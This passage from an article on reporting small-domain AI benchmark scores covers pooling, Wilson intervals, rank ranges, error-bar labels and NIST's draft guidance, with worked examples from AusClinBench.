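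The formula for grouped items gives a rough estimate of this effect. Twelve answers with a correlation of ρ inflate the improvement expected by chance by a factor of 1 + 11ρ. Raising it from 42 to 224 takes a factor of 5.3, which requires a correlation of about 0.39 beyond what the problem's general difficulty explains. Correlations of that size are plausible, since most systems were fairly consistent from run to run. The whole improvement could come from quirks on individual problems, or part of it could reflect real differences between domains. Repeating the same 15 or so problems per domain can't distinguish between these explanations.

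The shortage of problems also affects the comparison of domains. Their estimated accuracies range from 29% to 89%, yet the test for any difference in difficulty gives a chi-squared of 13.5 on 6 degrees of freedom, or p ≈ 0.04 (the paper reports 0.005). The finding that Grok-4 has the highest estimate in all seven domains is even weaker, because a model without system-by-domain terms ranks the systems in the same order in every domain, whatever the data.

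*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) found the opposite for questions about teaching, diet and caregiving. Adding 14 system-by-domain terms improved the fit by 1,609, about 115 times the improvement expected by chance if answers were independent. Its model also has no term for a system doing consistently worse on one group of questions, but that could explain the result only if the groups contained more than 100 answers per system. Real differences between domains are the more likely explanation, at least for these three very different subjects.

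### Hidden weaknesses and invented ones

Pooling does the most harm when a system is unusually weak in one domain. Suppose a system has an overall rate of 60% but a true rate of 10% in tax law. It will fail both tax questions 81% of the time, and with a prior worth ten items its estimated rate in tax law will then be 50%, the lowest that two items can produce. Getting the estimate below 30% would take 11 failures in a row.

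Pooling hides unusual strengths in the same way, which matters for dangerous abilities. If a system solves 5% of tasks overall but one of two network attacks, pooling gives an estimate of 12.5% for that domain. The Clopper–Pearson interval from the two attacks alone goes up to 98.7%. A safety team should use that upper limit, because it needs to know whether the domain is an exception, and large exceptions are unlikely under the prior used for pooling.

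Overall scores can hide the same unevenness. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly performance was spread over subdomains in 19 benchmarks. In the least even benchmarks, removing items from overrepresented subdomains substantially changed the overall scores. A full-pooling estimate for a small domain in such a benchmark would depend heavily on which other domains had the most items.

Without pooling, a system will often appear to have weak domains when it has none. A system with a true rate of 60% in all 12 domains, tested on two items in each, will score 0% in at least one domain 88% of the time, and in about two domains on average. Anyone who then avoids using the system in those domains, or trains it specifically on them, is responding to noise.

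Whether to use pooled or unpooled scores depends on the decision. A firm choosing a system for tax work based on only two tax questions will usually do better with the pooled estimate, which in practice means choosing the system that is best overall. A developer looking for weak spots can start from the unpooled scores, as long as they test new items in those domains before drawing any conclusion.

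Pooled scores are also harder to defend to the people they affect. Sinharay and colleagues acknowledge that the public may not like a reading score that depends partly on a writing score. They compare it to car insurance, where the premium depends on factors such as education and marital status as well as the driver's record. A developer could object in the same way if its system answered both tax questions correctly but ranked below one that got both wrong. One could reply that the higher-ranked system would probably do better on the next tax question, but this holds only if tax law resembles the domains that supplied the prior.

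## Writing up domain results

A published domain table should let readers see how much evidence is behind each score and repeat the comparisons themselves. In order, the steps are:

1. Before running any system, write down which items belong to each domain, which comparison matters most, and any pass mark, exclusion rule or minimum number of items.
2. Next to every percentage, print the number of correct answers and the number of items, such as 19/24 (79%).
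3. Add an interval, and name its method and confidence level in the caption.
4. Give each system a range of ranks, or leave out ranks if the domain is too small to narrow any range.
5. State the rule for ties and whether overall scores are macro-averages or micro-averages.
6. Release every system's result on every item.

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) shows why the first step matters. It tests 28 models on 142 questions about the rules Australian clinicians must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Before running any model, Epstein committed to one main question, whether the leading model's accuracy was measurably below or above 90%. After seeing results, he raised the pass mark from 90% to 95%, which made a verdict of failure easier to reach. He discloses the change and says that a verdict of failure would have kept the project going. The leader's 95% interval (87.1%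 to 96.0%) contains both pass marks, so the verdict is undecided under either one.

A comparison chosen in advance also needs less evidence to reach significance. Six discordant items are enough if they all favor the same model, but the first significant result takes at least 14 if Holm's correction covers all 378 pairs of models.

Each score also needs a complete label. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces every score to a benchmark, a split (such as algebra) and a metric. In its example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced-math split of MATH-500. The label should also include the benchmark's version, because revisions can change scores. When Epstein replaced free-text answers with a list of options on nine questions, every model's overall score rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points.

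In most domain tables, the fourth step will mean leaving out ranks. With 28 systems, no rank range can narrow unless some pair of systems has at least 11 discordant items, and the smallest domain in AusClinBench has 13 items.

Releasing item-level results can conflict with keeping questions out of training data. Epstein withholds 112 of the 142 questions and the raw outputs for that reason. A benchmark builder could still publish a grid of ones and zeros with domain labels and random item numbers. Readers could run exact tests on the grid, and it would contain no question text.

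Item-level records also make errors easier to fix. One AusClinBench answer key, on preventing recurrent rheumatic fever, came from guidance that Australia had replaced in 2020, and 19 of the 28 models had lost the mark for giving the current rule. Epstein rescored the stored answers without rerunning any models.

### Rewriting a real table

Epstein gives the leading model's domain results in one sentence. GPT-6 Astra Pro scores 79.2% on PBS authority, which covers the conditions for prescribing certain subsidised medicines, and between 92.3% and 100% on the other four domains.

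The first score must be 19 of 24. The benchmark has domains of 13 and 52 questions, so the 92.3% could be either 12 of 13 or 48 of 52. Two other published figures show which it is, because only one set of counts gives both 127 correct answers out of 137 scored questions and an average of 93.6% across the five domain scores.

| Domain | Correct | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBS authority | 19/24 | 79% | 60% to 91% |
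| Medicare billing | 48/52 | 92% | 82% to 97% |
| Immunisation and screening | 27/28 | 96% | 82% to 99% |
| Triage red flags | 20/20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| Obligations to the regulator (Ahpra) | 13/13 | 100% | 77% to 100% |
| All scored items (micro-average) | 127/137 | 93% | 87% to 96% |

These data support this sentence: "GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 19 of 24 PBS authority questions correctly (79%, 95% Wilson interval 60% to 91%), in the domain where the 28 models together also scored lowest."

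The results don't support the claim that "GPT-6 Astra Pro has mastered its obligations to the regulator but is weak on PBS authority." Its perfect score on the 13 regulator questions is compatible with a true rate of 77%, which is below the 79% it scored on PBS authority. Fisher's exact test comparing the two domains gives p = 0.14. The McNemar test doesn't apply because the domains contain different items.

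Comparing PBS authority with the other four domains combined (108 of 113 correct) gives p = 0.015. But PBS authority was singled out because it had the lowest score of the five, and a Bonferroni correction for that raises p to 0.075. The evidence is better that PBS questions are hard for models in general. Accuracy on them across all 28 models was 56%, which a bootstrap over items placed below accuracy in three of the other four domains. A buyer should therefore expect PBS authority to be a problem with most models, not this one in particular.

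In *Benchmarking an Evidence-Grounded Clinical Intelligence Layer on the ESAP 2025 Endocrinology Examination*, Hosseinian, Shahneh and colleagues (2026) give the number of questions of each type, but an interval only for the total score. Their system, Mirror, scores highest on diagnosis (91.2%) and lowest on diagnostic testing (85.1%). Those scores are 52 of 57 (Wilson interval 81% to 96%) and 40 of 47 (72% to 93%), so the order of the two could easily be luck. The counts for all the question types add up to 275 on a 120-question exam, so some questions count toward more than one type, and one hard question can lower several scores at once.

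The counts also let readers check the other scores. The table gives GPT-5.2 an overall score of 74.6% on 120 questions, but 89 correct would be 74.2% and 90 would be 75.0%. The score may be an average over several runs or have a different denominator. Either would change how a reader should calculate the interval.

### Cells too small to report

Someone with only two questions in a domain has four options.

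| Option | What readers get | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merge it with a related domain | A narrower interval | Differences between the merged domains disappear |
| Pool it with the other domains | A steadier estimate | The estimate mostly repeats the overall score and can hide a real exception |
| Show the count only ("1 of 2") | All the evidence, in a form that looks as thin as it is | Readers can still turn it into a percentage and rank by it |
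| Suppress it | Nothing to misread | The evidence is lost, even to someone who could combine it with other tests |

Showing the count is the best default, because it discards nothing and readers can do the merging or pooling themselves. Pooling answers across models can also show how models in general handle a set of questions. AusClinBench has five questions on which the official guideline gives no directive, so the right answer is to say so. Epstein considers five answers too few to rank any model and reports only the total for all 28 models, in which 115 of 140 answers gave a directive anyway. A buyer can't use that total to choose between models.

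Merging domains is risky when the builder has already seen the scores, because several groupings may sound sensible and give different results. For example, the leader's five AusClinBench domains could become "funding rules" (PBS authority and Medicare billing) and "everything else", with scores of 67 of 76 (88%) and 60 of 61 (98%), a gap of 10 points (p = 0.04). They could also become "patient care" (PBS authority, immunisation and triage) and "administration" (billing and obligations to the regulator), with scores of 66 of 72 (92%) and 61 of 65 (94%), and p = 0.75. A developer who wanted to hide the weak result would prefer the second grouping, while a critic would prefer the first. A builder who hasn't fixed the groups in advance should also publish the unmerged counts.

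Suppressing scores whose intervals are too wide causes a similar problem, because intervals are narrower near 0% and 100%. In the AusClinBench table, a limit of 30 points would hide the only weak result, the PBS authority score, whose interval is 31 points wide. It would keep the perfect score on 13 questions, the fewest of any domain, because that interval is 23 points wide. Setting a minimum number of items in advance avoids this.

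### Why official minimums don't transfer

Official statistics have used such minimums for years. NCES, which runs the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), publishes results for a group of school students only if its sample includes at least 62 of them from at least five sampling units. For proportions in US health statistics, slides from FCSM, a federal committee on statistical methods, give a minimum of 30 people. This minimum also applies to the effective sample size, which is smaller when people are sampled in clusters. According to the CDC, health statisticians also check the width of the Clopper–Pearson interval, so 30 people aren't always enough. They replace unreliable figures with an asterisk.

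A minimum of 62 scored questions per domain would suppress all five AusClinBench domains, and a minimum of 30 would leave only Medicare billing. Neither minimum was designed for AI benchmarks. NCES's *Minimum School and Student Sample Sizes for Reporting Group Results* bases the NAEP minimum on detecting an effect of a specific size. For example, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people if clustering doubles the variance (7.85 × 2 / 0.5²). For right-or-wrong items near 50%, half a standard deviation is 25 percentage points, far more than the gap between most leading systems. A benchmark meant to detect smaller gaps needs a higher minimum.

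The right minimum also depends on the consequences of the score. US states set their own minimums under a single education law, and All4Ed's *N Size in ESSA State Plans* (2018) lists values from 10 students in Utah to 30 in New York for holding schools accountable. New York's minimum for just reporting results is five. Center for Assessment's *Guidance for Addressing N-Size in School Accountability and Reporting Systems* defends lower minimums where the stakes are lower. It also suggests combining several years of data, and a benchmark builder could do something similar by adding new items with each release.

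According to AIR's *An Appraisal of Small Area Estimation Methods*, NAEP's minimum sample size rule frequently hides results for demographic minorities. A benchmark with the same rule would hide results for its rarest subjects, which other benchmarks may not cover.

A builder can instead choose the number of items based on the precision readers need. Near a score of 50%, the 95% Wilson margin is about 98/√(n + 4) points, where n is the number of items. A margin of 20 points therefore requires 21 independent items, and 15 points requires 39.

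### Labelling error bars

A bar of one standard error on each side of a score looks like a 95% interval but is only about half as wide. In large samples, such bars contain the true rate about 68% of the time. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) warns that readers treat a gap between two bars as near proof of a difference. When the one-standard-error bars of two independent and equally precise scores just touch, p is about 0.16, compared with about 0.006 when their 95% bars just touch.

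An unlabelled error bar could show a standard error or a 95% margin of error. Near a score of 50%, a bar of ±5 points corresponds to about 100 items if it is a standard error and about 384 if it is a 95% margin. Arawjo found that Scale AI prints scores with an unlabelled "±" and describes the figure only as a "range" on its full leaderboard.

He also quotes a label from Anthropic: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." This leaves open whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals, and at what confidence level. "Within problems" may also mean that Anthropic resampled only repeated attempts at the same problems, in which case the bars would be too narrow for a claim about the wider domain.

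A good error-bar caption is short. One chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses "Error bars represent 95% confidence intervals". For a small domain, the caption should also name the interval method.

Arawjo also suggests drawing each bar as a solid 95% interval that fades out towards the limits of the 99% and 99.9% intervals, because readers tend to treat values just inside a bar as possible and values just outside it as impossible.

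### What NIST asks for

On 30 January 2026, NIST released draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March. Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. The draft also advises evaluators not to make claims beyond what a benchmark covers.

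The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 distinguishes variation in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of test items, and suggests that evaluators "consider" reporting item-level results along with the totals. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to go further and recommend reporting how much each task's result varies between runs.

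The advice to report either intervals or standard errors is reasonable for a benchmark with thousands of items. But in a domain with only two items, an evaluator could follow it and still publish "0% ± 0" for a model that gets both items wrong.

As of early December 2026, NIST doesn't appear to have finalised AI 800-2. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) still linked to the initial draft. The guide tells evaluators to measure the components of an ability separately and mentions power analysis for judging how many items are needed, but interpreting results is outside its scope. A newer NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027 and covers a different type of evaluation.

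### Readers who want a single order

Many readers will object to a table without ranks because a buyer has to choose one system. Even a noisy score carries some information, so a buyer should pick the higher-scoring of two systems that cost the same. But a numbered list makes the difference between first and second place look as real as the difference between first and twentieth.

Sorting systems into groups keeps the part of the ranking that the data support. The table groups 25 models by their overall AusClinBench scores, leaving out three that Epstein tested under different conditions. It uses the rule he set before the first run, that two models differ if their 95% intervals don't overlap. Within each group, the models are in alphabetical order.

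| Group | Models | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| No model is clearly better | Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Astra Pro | 82.2% to 92.7% |
| Clearly worse than some, clearly better than others | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 | 69.3% to 79.6% |
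| Clearly better than no model | DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, Kimi K2.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large, Mistral Small, Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.5% to 66.4% |

A buyer can use the first group as a shortlist and choose from it by price, speed or how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining. The five models may not be equal, since their scores span more than 10 points.

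The boundaries between groups aren't sharp either. Gemini 3.8 Flash is in the second group because its interval lies below those of the two GPT-6 models, but that interval overlaps those of all three Claude models in the first group. When Epstein recorded prices in September, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $0.75 per million tokens, compared with $5 to $10 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. A buyer who can't afford the GPT-6 models would have good reason to consider it.

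### Checking a published table

A reader who has only the published table can still check a good deal:

- Find the number of items behind each score. If the table doesn't give it, look for the smallest step between scores.
- Multiply each percentage by the number of items. If the result isn't close to a whole number, the score is probably an average over runs, includes partial credit or has another denominator.
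- Work out how many answers separate two systems. On right-or-wrong items with one run each, a lead of five or fewer can't be significant on the exact McNemar test.
- Estimate the margin as 98/√(n + 4) points. It is a rough guide for scores far from 50%, so use a Wilson calculator for those.
- Read the label on the error bars. If they are standard errors, double them, and if they have no label, use the estimated margin instead.
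- Look at how the other systems did in the same domain. If they all scored low, the questions may simply be hard.
- Check whether the authors chose the domains, groups and pass mark before they saw the scores. If they don't say, assume that any domain they highlight is the most extreme of several.
- Recalculate the overall score with the other kind of average. If the leader changes, look for a small domain that decides the order.
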